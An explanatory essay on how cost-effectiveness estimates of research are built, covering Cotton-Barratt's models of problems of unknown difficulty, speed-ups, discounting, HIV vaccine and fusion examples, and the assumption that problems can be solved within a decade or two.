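# Cost-effectiveness estimates of research and the assumption that problems can be solved soon

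## What does a cost-effectiveness estimate of research try to measure?

A cost-effectiveness estimate measures how much good a project does per unit of money or work. Governments, foundations and individual donors use these estimates to choose between projects, such as between two vaccines, or between medical research and the delivery of existing medicines. Research funders usually need to know the marginal figure, which is the good that one more dollar or one more year of a scientist's time would add to what the field already does. This can differ greatly from the average. Saulius Šimčikas (2019), in *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading*, gives the example of a charity that already distributes medicine where a disease is most common, so the next donation pays for a distribution where fewer people have it.

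Many cost-effectiveness estimates of research assume that a problem will or could be solved within about ten to twenty years. Analysts sometimes state this near-term solvability assumption as a date and sometimes leave it implicit in their choice of which years' benefits to count. The assumption may be reasonable for many vaccines, but it is clearly wrong for a long-horizon goal, which people have little chance of reaching for many decades or centuries, whatever they spend now.

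### Known costs and unknown difficulty

Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria are the standard example of a project with a roughly known cost per unit of benefit. In August 2026, the charity evaluator GiveWell described a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 per death averted. That figure could be wrong, but people can measure the uncertain parts. GiveWell lists these as how well nets reduce malaria cases, how many children in particular areas catch malaria and die of it, and how long a net keeps protecting people.

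*Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) is an overview of a series of articles that Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote for the Global Priorities Project about problems whose difficulty we can't measure in advance. He defines a problem's difficulty as the total resources that people must spend to solve it, and assumes that they have no partial solution before they reach that total. Cotton-Barratt thinks we don't know, even to an order of magnitude, how difficult it is to build a fusion power plant or to prove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but someone could work out how much it would cost.

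His rough test for ignorance this deep is whether, for every amount X, you would put at most a 30% probability on the difficulty lying between X and ten times X. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over the four tenfold ranges from $10 billion to $100 trillion puts 25% on each, and so passes the test. Breaking the problem into parts often doesn't help, because one part may hold nearly all of the difficulty, and quick progress on the others is then very weak evidence of how much is left.

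Cotton-Barratt says that a fixed threshold is a simplification, and economists have modeled the problem in other ways. In Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), a person thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Difficulty in this model determines how fast effort on a good approach leads to success.

Difficulty is an amount of resources, not a number of years. In *Vaccine Research and Development*, Hecht, Jamison and colleagues (2011) assumed that the world would spend $900 million a year for 19 more years and then have an HIV vaccine, which puts the remaining difficulty at $17.1 billion. According to IAVI (2025), a non-profit that develops HIV vaccines, research funding fell from a high of $981 million in 2007 to $671 million in 2023. At the 2023 rate, the same $17.1 billion would take more than 25 years to spend. The difficulty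 is the same in this example, but the time to solution (the number of years until someone solves the problem) has grown by a third.

### Chance, counterfactuals and discounting

Since research may fail, analysts estimate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In Šimčikas's example, a 50% chance of saving ten children has the same expected value as a certainty of saving five, though the two prospects are clearly different. Research often offers a much smaller chance of a much larger benefit. A project with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives.

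The second ingredient is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the extra work. GiveWell thinks 46 million of its 92 million nets would not otherwise reach anyone. The other 46 million would have arrived anyway, so counting all 92 million overstates how many nets the grant adds.

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of later benefits. At 3% a year, $100 that arrives in 20 years counts as 100/1.03²⁰, or about $55 today. Analysts discount partly because money has other uses and a dollar invested now would probably be worth more later, and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. Net present value is the total discounted value of future benefits minus discounted costs. A benefit of $100 a year for 25 years adds up to $2,500, but at 3% its present value is about $1,740. Discounting reduces future costs too. Hecht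 and colleagues put the present value of their $17.1 billion of vaccine research at roughly $13.9 billion. People disagree about how to choose the rate, and over long periods the choice can decide the result.

### Why most research buys years

Suppose that a grant leads to a discovery. If the problem was solvable and other people were working on it, they would probably have made the discovery later without the grant. Cotton-Barratt therefore values the grant by its speed-up, the amount of time by which extra work brings a solution forward. The grant's value is the benefit of having the solution during that time, rather than all the benefits the discovery ever brings.

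Some historical evidence supports this way of counting. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, notes that agriculture arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever began it first mostly made it come sooner. Ord calls this kind of shift an "advancement" and reserves "speed-up" for a lasting increase in the pace of progress. He is less sure about the phonetic alphabet, which appeared only once, and the industrial revolution, since scholars still argue over whether it would have happened at all had it not started as it did.

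The choice between the two ways of counting can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. *The Astonishing Returns of Investing in Global Health R&D* (2015), an essay on the economist Larry Summers's website, uses the polio vaccine as its leading example. The March of Dimes, an American charity, spent about $26 million on developing the vaccine in the 1950s, and savings on treatment have since given the United States a net benefit of around $180 billion, or almost $7,000 for every dollar spent. That figure counts every year of polio vaccination since then as a result of the charity's spending, as if nobody else would ever have made a vaccine. If another group would have made one five years later, and the $180 billion came in evenly over sixty years, the charity's spending gained five years of benefits, worth $15 billion. That is about $580 per dollar, which is still a superb return but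 one twelfth of the first figure.

The same reasoning applies to fusion, except that nobody has the solution yet. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research and that working fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year. If the field's spending stayed level and success were certain, an extra $5 billion now would fund a year's work in advance and bring fusion power one year sooner, so each extra dollar would buy $200 of benefit. But success is far from certain. Cotton-Barratt supposes a 50% chance of a solution by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far, and his formula then gives about $22 per dollar. He offers this as a sketch and says that a more careful calculation would need better-researched numbers.

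A second, smaller gain from an early solution is that the money that would have been spent finishing the job can go to something else. Cotton-Barratt includes this in his model but doubts that it often changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

If the difficulty of the problem is fixed, spending 11% more each year would cut the 19 years of HIV vaccine research by about 1.9 years. Hecht and colleagues were more cautious, assuming that an extra $100 million a year, the same 11% increase, would save either 1.05 or 0.42 years. The experts they spoke to thought more money was unlikely to speed any single vaccine candidate through its trials, but might widen the range of candidates. Valuing a year of healthy life at $5,000, Hecht and colleagues estimated that a speed-up of 1.05 years would be worth $73.5 billion, against a net extra research cost of about $0.7 billion. They call the exercise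 hypothetical, and the ratio of benefit to cost is only as reliable as the assumed time savings.

A deadline problem is one whose solution is worth much only if it arrives before some event, so the value of extra work on it depends on how much the work raises the chance of a solution in time. Cotton-Barratt mentions the case of breaking a cipher to read one message, with techniques that nobody expects to need again. If the message gives the time of an attack, a solution the day after is worthless, and a solution a year before is hardly better than one a week before. Suppose a solution in time is worth $1 billion, and a grant raises the chance of it from 40% to 42%. The grant is then worth $20 million. Any years it takes off the expected date matter only through their contribution to that increase of two percentage points.

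Hecht and colleagues gave a 10% probability to a future in which an effective cure for HIV is available by 2030 and the epidemic is nearly over. A vaccine would then have minimal value, however much it had cost. A rival solution can therefore create a deadline that nobody knows in advance, and an analyst who counts only the years gained will miss it.

### Three lengths of time

The HIV study also distinguishes three periods that are easy to confuse. The first is the time to solution. In 2011, the scientists whom Hecht and colleagues interviewed expected proof that a vaccine worked by 2020 to 2025. The second is the lag from solution to use. Licensing and building up manufacturing would take about five more years, so large-scale vaccination could start between 2025 and 2030. The third is how long the benefits last, or at least how long the analyst counts them, which here was about 25 years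 from the vaccine's first use.

A vaccine can be in use for decades before it saves money on treatment. Joshua Salomon (2011), in a review also titled *Vaccine Research and Development*, traced the costs and savings for a child vaccinated at about age 10. On the study's assumptions, the average infection happens at 25 and treatment becomes necessary around eight years later. The health service therefore pays for the vaccine some 23 years before it saves anything on treatment.

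How much a delay matters depends on the discount rate. When the funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) estimated the social returns to research in general, it left out the delay before new knowledge raises productivity because it expected this would not change the results much. That is reasonable at its discount rate of 0.2% a year, since a 50-year delay removes only about a tenth of the value. At 3%, the same delay would remove more than three quarters.

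The estimated value of a speed-up depends on when the third period ends. A bednet in the Congo provides benefits for only the 18 to 24 months it lasts, but knowledge has no such end date, so the analyst has to choose one. Hecht and colleagues counted benefits to 2054 for a vaccine that arrives in 2030 and to 2064 for one that arrives in 2040, so the end date moves with the arrival date. If the epidemic follows current trends and a year of life is worth $1,000, the ten-year delay reduces total undiscounted benefits only slightly, from $2.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion. At a 3% discount rate, they fall by 30%, from $812 billion to $565 billion. Most of the modelled value of an earlier vaccine in this case therefore comes from the discount rate, not from extra years of protection. Ord makes the general point about the whole of human history. Reaching a better state sooner adds time in that state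 if the end date is fixed, but not if the end comes earlier by the same amount.

These periods are not interchangeable. For example, an estimate may include a hundred years of benefits and still assume that the discovery will be made in ten years.

### When the solution is a century away

There is still no HIV vaccine. IAVI's *The world needs an HIV vaccine*, from January 2026, reports more than 20 clinical trials under way, but the vaccine trials in IAVI's own pipeline are all in Phase 1, the earliest stage of testing in people. The 2011 study took 2030 as the most probable year of introduction and 2040 as the pessimistic case. When Salomon varied the main assumptions one at a time, the year of introduction affected the estimate least and the value placed on a year of life affected it most. This is reassuring for a funder who is unsure between 2030 and 2040, but it doesn't show how the estimate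 would change if the vaccine arrived in 2130.

Cotton-Barratt saw this kind of limit in his own method. His formula suits problems that might be easy, even if they might also be extremely hard. He described sending people to other stars as "necessarily hard and not solvable soon", and expected the standard assumption about difficulty to be badly wrong in that case. An extra dollar for fusion research may bring forward a power plant that people now alive will use. For star travel, it is much less clear what an extra dollar brings forward, by how much, or whether anyone will still be using the research by the time such travel is possible. This raises the question of what happens to cost-effectiveness estimates of research when a solution is a hundred or more years away, rather than ten or twenty.

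## How do the standard models value work on a problem of unknown difficulty?

In articles from 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt puts a dollar value on research in two steps. He first estimates how likely an extra dollar is to solve the problem, then estimates what a solution is worth if other people would probably find it later anyway. He calls the models crude but easy to work with, and he intended them for Fermi estimates, quick calculations meant to get the order of magnitude right.

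### From ignorance to a probability

The models cover problems that people need to solve only once, such as answering a scientific question. They treat the difficulty as a fixed but unknown threshold.

Suppose that you know nothing about a problem, including the rough scale of it. Your beliefs should then have the same shape whether you count difficulty in thousands of dollars or in billions. Statisticians call this a scale-free prior (a prior is what you believe before you see evidence), and the only distributions that satisfy it are power laws. If the world has already spent an amount z without success, you can rule out every difficulty below z and rescale the rest. The result is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds some larger amount t is (z/t)^α. The number α, called the shape parameter, sets how quickly very high difficulties become unlikely. It follows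 that:

chance of success from one extra unit of resources = α/z

If α is 1 and the world has spent $100 billion without solving the problem, the next $1 billion has about a 1% chance of solving it. After $200 billion without success, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose artificial intelligence, but he sees several problems with it. The parameter α is hard to choose from first principles, though one could estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. The distribution also implies that every problem is solvable, which is false, and that there is always a real chance of success in the next minute, even when we can see that nobody is that close.

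His alternative is the box model. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, most people's beliefs about a very uncertain difficulty would form a smooth curve with one broad hump. The box model replaces the hump with a rectangle between a lower limit x and an upper limit y:

chance of success before spending reaches z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

For the earlier example of a difficulty between $10 billion and $100 trillion, the chance of success is 25% after $100 billion of total spending, 50% after $1 trillion and 75% after $10 trillion. Every doubling of total resources adds the same chance of success, so the expected returns are logarithmic. In the example Cotton-Barratt drew, the rectangle differs from the curve by little more than a factor of two over the central range.

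The slope of this function gives the value of one more unit, which is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the world has reached z without success, the part of the box below z drops out and the chance rises slightly:

chance of success from one extra unit after z = 1/(z × ln(y/z))

At $100 billion in the same example, this raises the chance that the next $1 billion solves the problem from about 0.11% to 0.14%. The Pareto and box models therefore agree on the main point, that the chance from an extra dollar falls in proportion to what people have already spent. The analyst also has to guess a shape parameter for the Pareto model or an upper limit on difficulty for the box model, and Cotton-Barratt thinks the upper limit is easier to guess.

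The flat rectangle fits poorly when people know more about the problem. If part of the task is routine work that will take 1,000 units, the total difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If people already have a slow but reliable method that takes 100,000 units, much of the probability is at that figure, and research can only help by finding something quicker.

### What a single funder gains by not waiting

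*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) starts with a field's only funder, who can spend a dollar on research either today or a year from now. By the end of next year the total amount of research is the same either way, so the funder only needs to compare what happens before then.

Spending the dollar today gives a chance k/z of having the solution a year sooner, where k is α in the Pareto model and 1/ln(y/z) in the box model. If the analyst gives only a probability p that a solution arrives by the time spending reaches y, k is p/ln(y/z). If B is the benefit of having the solution for that extra year, the expected gain from acting today is kB/z. The gain from waiting is the interest rate, i. The funder should keep spending until the two gains are equal, at z = kB/i.

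Cotton-Barratt's example uses an interest rate of 3% and sets k at 1/15, which corresponds roughly to an even chance of success before total research reaches a thousand times today's level. The funder should then spend until the total reaches about 2.2 times the discovery's yearly benefit, or $2.2 billion for a discovery worth $1 billion a year. After that, the next dollar would do more good earning interest.

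This comparison also assumes that the funder can move research freely from one year to the next, which is only roughly true because scientists are harder to move than money. It further assumes that the value of extra research rises to a single peak over time. Otherwise spending today could look better than spending next year and still be worse than spending in thirty years.

### When other people are already working on the problem

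Most funders join a field where others will continue the work without them. Suppose the field would solve the problem in year n and spends R(n) in that year. An extra dollar now means the field needs one dollar less in year n to reach the threshold, which brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years. In the fusion example, this is about six thousandths of a second, which is worth the $200 mentioned earlier if success is certain.

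Nobody knows the year of the solution, so Cotton-Barratt weights each possible year by its probability. With p(n) as the chance of a solution in year n and B(n) as the present value of having it one year sooner, the expected value of the extra dollar is:

the sum over all years n of p(n) × B(n) / R(n)

To turn this sum into a formula short enough for a quick estimate, he needs the following assumptions:

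- The problem has a single threshold, all resources count equally towards it, and the solution arrives all at once.
- Other funders don't change their plans because of the extra dollar until someone solves the problem.
- The value of having the solution in a given year doesn't depend on how long people have already had it.
- The field's yearly spending has grown at a constant rate f and will continue to do so. Total spending to date then grows at the same rate, and equals roughly R(0)/f, where R(0) is this year's spending.
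- Difficulty follows the box model between today's total z and an upper limit y, with a probability p that the solution arrives before y.
- A year's benefit has the same present value B whenever the solution arrives. This is plausible if the benefit grows with the economy and the growth cancels out the discount rate.
- The growth rate f is small, and y is many times larger than z.

Since total spending grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. The annual chance of solving the problem is therefore constant until the total reaches y. If that takes N years, the annual chance is p/N, and N is about ln(y/z)/f.

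The other part of the sum shrinks over time. As the field grows, one dollar is a smaller fraction of a year's spending and buys a shorter speed-up, so each year's contribution is smaller than the last by a factor of 1 + f. A series that shrinks in this way adds up to about 1/f times its first term. Multiplying everything together gives (p/N) × (B/R(0)) × (1/f), and once ln(y/z)/f replaces N, the growth rate cancels out:

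value of an extra dollar = pB / (R(0) × ln(y/z))

For fusion, B is $1,000 billion, R(0) is $5 billion, p is 0.5 and y/z is 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6. The formula gives 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 per dollar.

Adding up the value year by year gives nearly the same answer. If funding grows at 3% a year, total spending takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold, and the annual chance of solution is 0.32%. The first year contributes 0.32% of $200, or 64 cents. All the years together are worth about 33 times as much, or roughly $21, and the small difference comes from the approximations. The earliest years contribute most, which matters a great deal if the solution can't come early. All four inputs are illustrative guesses.

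The formula leaves out the money that becomes available for other uses once the problem is solved. Cotton-Barratt values this at pVf/(i × ln(y/z)) per dollar, where V is how useful the money is in other people's hands compared with your own. With V at 0.8 and both the growth rate and the interest rate at 3%, this term adds about 9 cents to the $22. The term matters more for cheap problems that people expect to solve soon.

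He is less sure that other funders won't respond. Early work might show that a problem is promising and attract money, or it might use up the best opportunities and lead others to give less. He guesses that an extra grant doesn't change what others give in the very short term, might attract funding in the medium term, and perhaps displaces it in the long term. He expects his assumptions to introduce an error of no more than a factor of two or three in most cases, though he had done only a little work applying the model.

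### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The formula has the same structure as an informal method that GiveWell and the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours used for choosing between causes. They asked how large a problem is (its scale, or importance), how few resources it already receives (its neglectedness), and how easily extra resources lead to progress on it (its tractability). In the formula, B is the scale, 1/R(0) is the neglectedness, and p/ln(y/z) is the tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce this method, and he takes the match as some evidence that it is robust.

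Fin Moorhouse (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, gives the usual definitions:

- importance = good done per percent of the problem solved
- tractability = percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
- neglectedness = percent increase in resources per extra dollar

When you multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. This is true of any problem by definition, so the framework alone doesn't show how returns change as a field grows. Assuming that importance and tractability stay constant as spending rises is an empirical claim, equivalent to assuming logarithmic returns. The match that Cotton-Barratt found is weaker evidence than it looks, because the box model already assumes logarithmic returns.

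Evaluators can also easily count neglectedness twice. A crowded field may seem intractable simply because others have already done the easy work, but its lower neglectedness score already accounts for that. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* recommends asking how tractable the problem would be if nobody were working on it.

The formula is attractive because the input that is hardest to guess has the least effect on the answer. Suppose the upper limit for fusion is 10,000 times what the world has spent so far instead of 100 times, and p is still 0.5. This hundredfold increase only doubles ln(y/z), so the value of a dollar falls from $22 to $11. By contrast, a hundredfold error in the yearly benefit changes the answer a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt calls this fortunate, since estimating how much work a problem still needs involves more guesswork than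 estimating its neglectedness or even its scale.

However, the logarithm only reduces the effect of errors in y/z. Cotton-Barratt splits tractability into three factors: p, 1/ln(y/z), and a correction θ for how far reality departs from the box model. An error in p or θ changes the estimate proportionally. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero, and so is the value of the work. For sending people to other stars, θ may be close to zero, because today's spending probably hasn't reached the range of difficulties where success is plausible.

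Moorhouse describes another mistake, replacing the whole range of difficulties with a single best guess. He considers problems where a partial solution is worth nothing and the work must succeed by some date. Suppose the rest of the world will spend $100 billion by then and you can add $10 billion. If your best guess of the difficulty is $105 billion and you treat it as certain, your money raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%. If the difficulty could lie anywhere between $30 billion and $300 billion under the box model, your money raises the chance by about 4 percentage points. With a range from $10 billion to $100 trillion, it adds only 1 point. The work may still be worthwhile, but the best guess overstates its value by a factor of 25 to 100.

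Multiplying averages can also mislead. In an example adapted from Moorhouse, a coin flip decides which of two puzzles you get. One pays $1,000 but you have a 0.1% chance of solving it, and the other pays $1 and you will almost certainly solve it. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying them suggests that trying is worth about $250. The true expected prize is about $1, because the large prize comes with the tiny chance. Someone who estimates scale and tractability separately and multiplies the averages makes the same mistake whenever the more valuable problems are also harder.

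### How much can tractability vary?

If the logarithm dampens differences in difficulty, tractability shouldn't vary much between problems. Thomas Kwa (2022) defends this claim in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He notes that 80,000 Hours let its tractability scores range over four orders of magnitude, and thinks two or three is more realistic for the problems people spend time analysing. His argument bears on claims that one cause is 300 times larger than another but also 100 times less tractable.

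Kwa measures tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, and takes 10% as typical. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same expected 10%. He thinks humanity could do much better than that on most problems that are solvable in theory, including starting a Mars colony and settling the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. A problem ten times more tractable than average would be completely solved by a single doubling, and such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten on either side of the typical figure, a hundredfold range.

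The box model leads to a similar conclusion. If a solution certainly lies somewhere in the box, the chance of success per doubling, before anyone starts work, is one divided by the number of doublings that fit in the box. A 10% chance means ten doublings, so the highest possible difficulty is about a thousand times the lowest. A 1% chance means a hundred doublings, so the highest is about 10³⁰ times the lowest. Nobody is that uncertain about the research budget a problem requires. A problem with a 1% chance per doubling therefore may be impossible, or today's spending on it is still far below the range where success could happen.

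These are close to the exceptions that Kwa allows. Some problems may be unsolvable in theory. Teleportation, for example, may violate the laws of physics. Other problems have no plan of attack. Kwa quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that his colleagues didn't work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success would have been worth any sum of money, because "we do not have an attack". Even if teleportation is possible, the most useful step now might be to study some area of physics in the hope of finding a theory that allows it, and Kwa thinks such an indirect route is unlikely to work.

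Kwa also excludes problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. For example, each bag of rubbish cleared from a backyard costs about the same, so each dollar achieves about as much as the one before, regardless of how neglected the problem is.

Readers who replied to Kwa questioned how often logarithmic returns hold. One said that logarithmic returns describe what to expect when you know nothing about a problem, and that knowledge of its structure should override them. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million gave no real chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did give a real chance. Small early grants can still do good by attracting larger ones, but here everyone could see that far more than $2 million was coming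 anyway.

Another reader argued that the model fails for extremely neglected problems, since people may have neglected them for a reason. This reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find any organisation working on it, so donors had nowhere to send money. They could pay to set up new organisations, but it isn't clear that the resulting progress would follow a logarithm.

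A third exchange concerned a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One side said the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours should usually be above 1%, because the student might find a trick. The other side replied that a student who can't learn new material may have run out of methods to try, in which case a chance below 1% is reasonable. The two sides disagreed partly about whether a research field is more like a student who can learn new material or one who can't.

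When another reader asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion, Kwa replied that he was assuming something that implies it, namely that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness. That fairly describes the argument. It shows that anyone who believes in logarithmic returns and has a plan of attack should be suspicious of a claim that one problem is a thousand times less tractable than another, but not that a particular problem has logarithmic returns.

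### From single problems to whole fields

For a single problem, the expected returns are logarithmic, but the actual returns are zero until it is solved. In a field with many problems, actual progress may also be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt explains this by assuming that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

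A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten discoveries cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. The three groups bring similar benefits, so each roughly tenfold increase in total spending buys a similar amount of progress.

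Real researchers don't know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on all its problems at once. The field had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under a logarithmic law, an extra unit of work after 1,000 units would return one fifth as much as an extra unit after 200. In his model, it returned about one quarter as much. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return fell by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 2 expected under the logarithmic law, because the field was running out of problems and could concentrate on those that remained. He doubts that this happens often, since real fields tend to find more questions as they grow.

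If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, progress should be steady over time, which is easier to check against history. According to Cotton-Barratt, Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who studied the growth of science, started from the history in 1978. He saw that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and concluded that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after his own model had led him to the same prediction.

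Roland Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the idea in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, using data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data broadly fit Rescher's principle except in the early phases of each discipline, when the output of first-rate work grew more like the square root of the effort. Under a square-root law, four times the effort brings twice the output, so extra work in a young field yields more than it would under a logarithmic law. The relationship also fluctuated strongly over time.

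The result depends on what counts as progress. Wagner-Döbler found constant or increasing returns in mathematics when he counted new formulas and theorems of every kind. Rescher holds in *Quality Retardation* (2009) that the higher the standard of quality, the more the growth of knowledge slows. A logarithm may therefore fit first-rate discoveries but not routine results, which can also be useful.

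Drug development provides more recent evidence. Cotton-Barratt notes that new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing resources. J. W. Scannell, in an essay for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold over several decades up to 2010. Cotton-Barratt accepts that this trend may not be entirely due to researchers finding the easy drugs first. If other changes also made drug development less productive, the decline would look like the result of a logarithmic law even though it had other causes.

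The evidence from agriculture is harder to interpret. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) summarises work by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that crop research grew by a factor of 6 to 24 while soybean yields rose at a fairly constant 1% a year. But a constant percentage increase means each year adds more tonnes than the last. Returns are logarithmic here only if progress is measured in percentage gains, so a funder who cares about tonnes of food would undervalue the research by applying the logarithmic law to tonnes. Economists often model research with a different function, the Jones law of motion. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for fitting this function to data, describes problems that can make the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

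Cotton-Barratt calls his law a first approximation and expects it to fail both early and late in a field's life. Returns may be higher than it predicts early on, which agrees with Wagner-Döbler's result, and lower once few problems remain.

### An estimate for medical research

Analysts who evaluate a whole field can observe how fast it has been progressing, so they don't have to guess the difficulty of any one problem. Cotton-Barratt used this approach to estimate the value of medical research in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Giving What We Can described the estimate in *How valuable is medical research?* (2014).

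The world spent about $270 billion a year on medical research. Cotton-Barratt raised this to $600 billion to include talent and other inputs that money doesn't measure, and assumed growth of 3% a year. Life expectancy had been rising by two years per decade, but not all of that came from research, and research also improves the quality of life. He guessed that each year of medical progress adds 0.05 QALYs to a person's lifetime total, and that 3 billion people benefit. Since about one in 70 of them dies each year, a year of research produces roughly 2 million QALYs for each later year that people have the knowledge.

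Without that year of research, other scientists would have made the same discoveries later. The extra research therefore puts medicine slightly ahead. Under logarithmic returns, the size of this lead depends on the extra work as a fraction of all the work done so far. Because that total grows by 3% a year, the lead shrinks by about 3% a year. Adding up the shrinking benefits gives about 33 times the first year's benefit, or roughly 70 million QALYs for $600 billion. That is about $8,500 per QALY, with a rough 90% confidence interval from $2,000 to $36,000.

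At that price, medical research is a better buy than many treatments in rich countries, since the British health service would typically pay up to about $50,000 per QALY, but Giving What We Can concluded that it is typically less effective than the best direct help for poor countries. Research on neglected diseases may be an exception. Max Dalton applied the single-problem models to vaccines and treatments for these diseases, and according to Cotton-Barratt, Dalton's figures suggest that carefully chosen research could do more good per dollar than the best direct health programmes then available.

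The factor of 33 is one divided by the growth rate. At 2% growth it would be 50, and at 5% it would be 20, so the result is moderately sensitive to a forecast of funding decades ahead. The result depends even more directly on the 0.05 QALYs, for which Cotton-Barratt gave a range from 0.015 to 0.15. He could base that guess on decades of rising life expectancy, but nobody has come measurably closer to sending people to another star, so the same method would have no rate of progress to start from.

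## Where do the models assume that a solution is near?

Cotton-Barratt's single-problem models don't need a rate of past progress, so an analyst can apply them to star travel. The result would mean very little, because the models include some chance that the first crew reaches another star this year. Other estimates of research instead assume a fixed year for the solution, or stop counting benefits after ten or forty years, so that a later solution adds nothing to the estimate. All three are forms of the near-term solvability assumption. An estimate can contain one without the others, and they lead to different errors.

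### A date for the solution

The HIV vaccine study assumed that a vaccine would arrive in 2030, or in 2040 in the pessimistic case. Marshall and Brennan (2001), in *Issues in benefit-cost analysis of agricultural research projects*, set out a general version of this method for Australian farm research. The analyst enters the year when farmers would start using an innovation if the project goes ahead, and the later year when they would have had something similar anyway, from other scientists or their own experiments.

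In their example, a project costs $200,000 a year for three years, followed by two years of further development at $100,000 a year. Farmers then begin to adopt the result, and its benefits rise to $500,000 a year over five years, stay there for seven years and fall to zero over another four. At a discount rate of 7%, the project has a net present value of $1,458,000 if nobody else would have done the work. If others would have done identical work three years later, the figure falls to $268,000, because the project only brings the same costs and benefits forward by three years, which is worth 1 − 1/1.07³, or about 18%, of the original figure. If the others still spend their money, the project's net present value is −$517,000.

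The analyst treats both arrival dates as known. This assumption is easier to defend for wheat than for fusion, because there are decades of crop yield records. Marshall and Brennan recommend using trends in such records to estimate how long the innovation would take without the project. They also cite Cox and colleagues, who found that productivity gains from Australian farm research came at least ten years after the spending.

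An estimate can depend on when research succeeds without including a date. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to give away and considers spending $1 million of it on research, with a 5% chance of finding a programme that does 50% more good per dollar than its current best one. If the research succeeds, the remaining $99 million will do as much good as $148.5 million spent on the current programme. The expected gain is 5% of the $49.5 million difference, or about $2.5 million, so the research looks well worth its cost. But this calculation assumes that the $99 million is still unspent when the result arrives. If the foundation spends it evenly over ten years and the result takes eight, only a fifth of the money can go to the better programme. The expected gain is then about $0.5 million, half the cost of the research.

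### A chance of success from the first year

The box model has no set date for a solution, but it sets the lower limit on difficulty at the amount the world has already spent, so the next dollar could solve the problem. In the fusion example, the 0.32% annual chance of a solution adds up to about 3% over the next decade, whether or not anyone has a design that could work by then.

Cotton-Barratt warns that for star travel the box model "will be badly wrong", or that the box should start above what the world has spent so far. If the box starts there, the annual chance of a solution is zero until total spending reaches the lower limit. When he invited others to use his short formula, he told them to check that a solution in the next decade or two was plausible, even if unlikely.

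His rule for a field's only funder has the same problem. The funder weighs the chance of a solution a year sooner against a year's interest. If a solution is impossible this year, acting now gains nothing, so the interest is worth more. The same is true next year and the year after, so a funder who follows the rule never starts, and nobody ever solves the problem. The rule fails because comparing each year only with the next is enough only if the value of extra research has a single peak over time, which isn't the case when there is a long stretch of years at the start when a solution is impossible.

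Funders who want a forward-looking estimate have had few alternatives. Giving What We Can's *Cause Area*, a 2016 review of medical research, drew on several hundred publications of some relevance. Most of the evaluations among them assessed finished research, for which the date of the solution was already known. The reviewer found only one model that estimated in advance how much good an extra dollar would do. It came from the Global Priorities Project, for which Cotton-Barratt wrote his articles. The reviewer had earlier used it to estimate returns on research into several diseases, and described the results as highly uncertain.

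### A last year for counting benefits

Health economists often have to say how long an answer will stay useful. A health service chooses between treatments on incomplete evidence, and another trial might show that it chose the wrong one. In value-of-information analysis, analysts estimate how much an average patient would gain if the choice were based on better evidence, then multiply that by the number of patients who will face the choice. The expected value of perfect information is the result for an imaginary trial that removes all doubt, so no real trial can be worth more.

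The number of patients depends on how many years the analyst counts. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial on these methods, reports that analysts have used between 5 and 15 years in practice. For example:

- *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, a Swedish study, assumed 988 users a year for 5 years.
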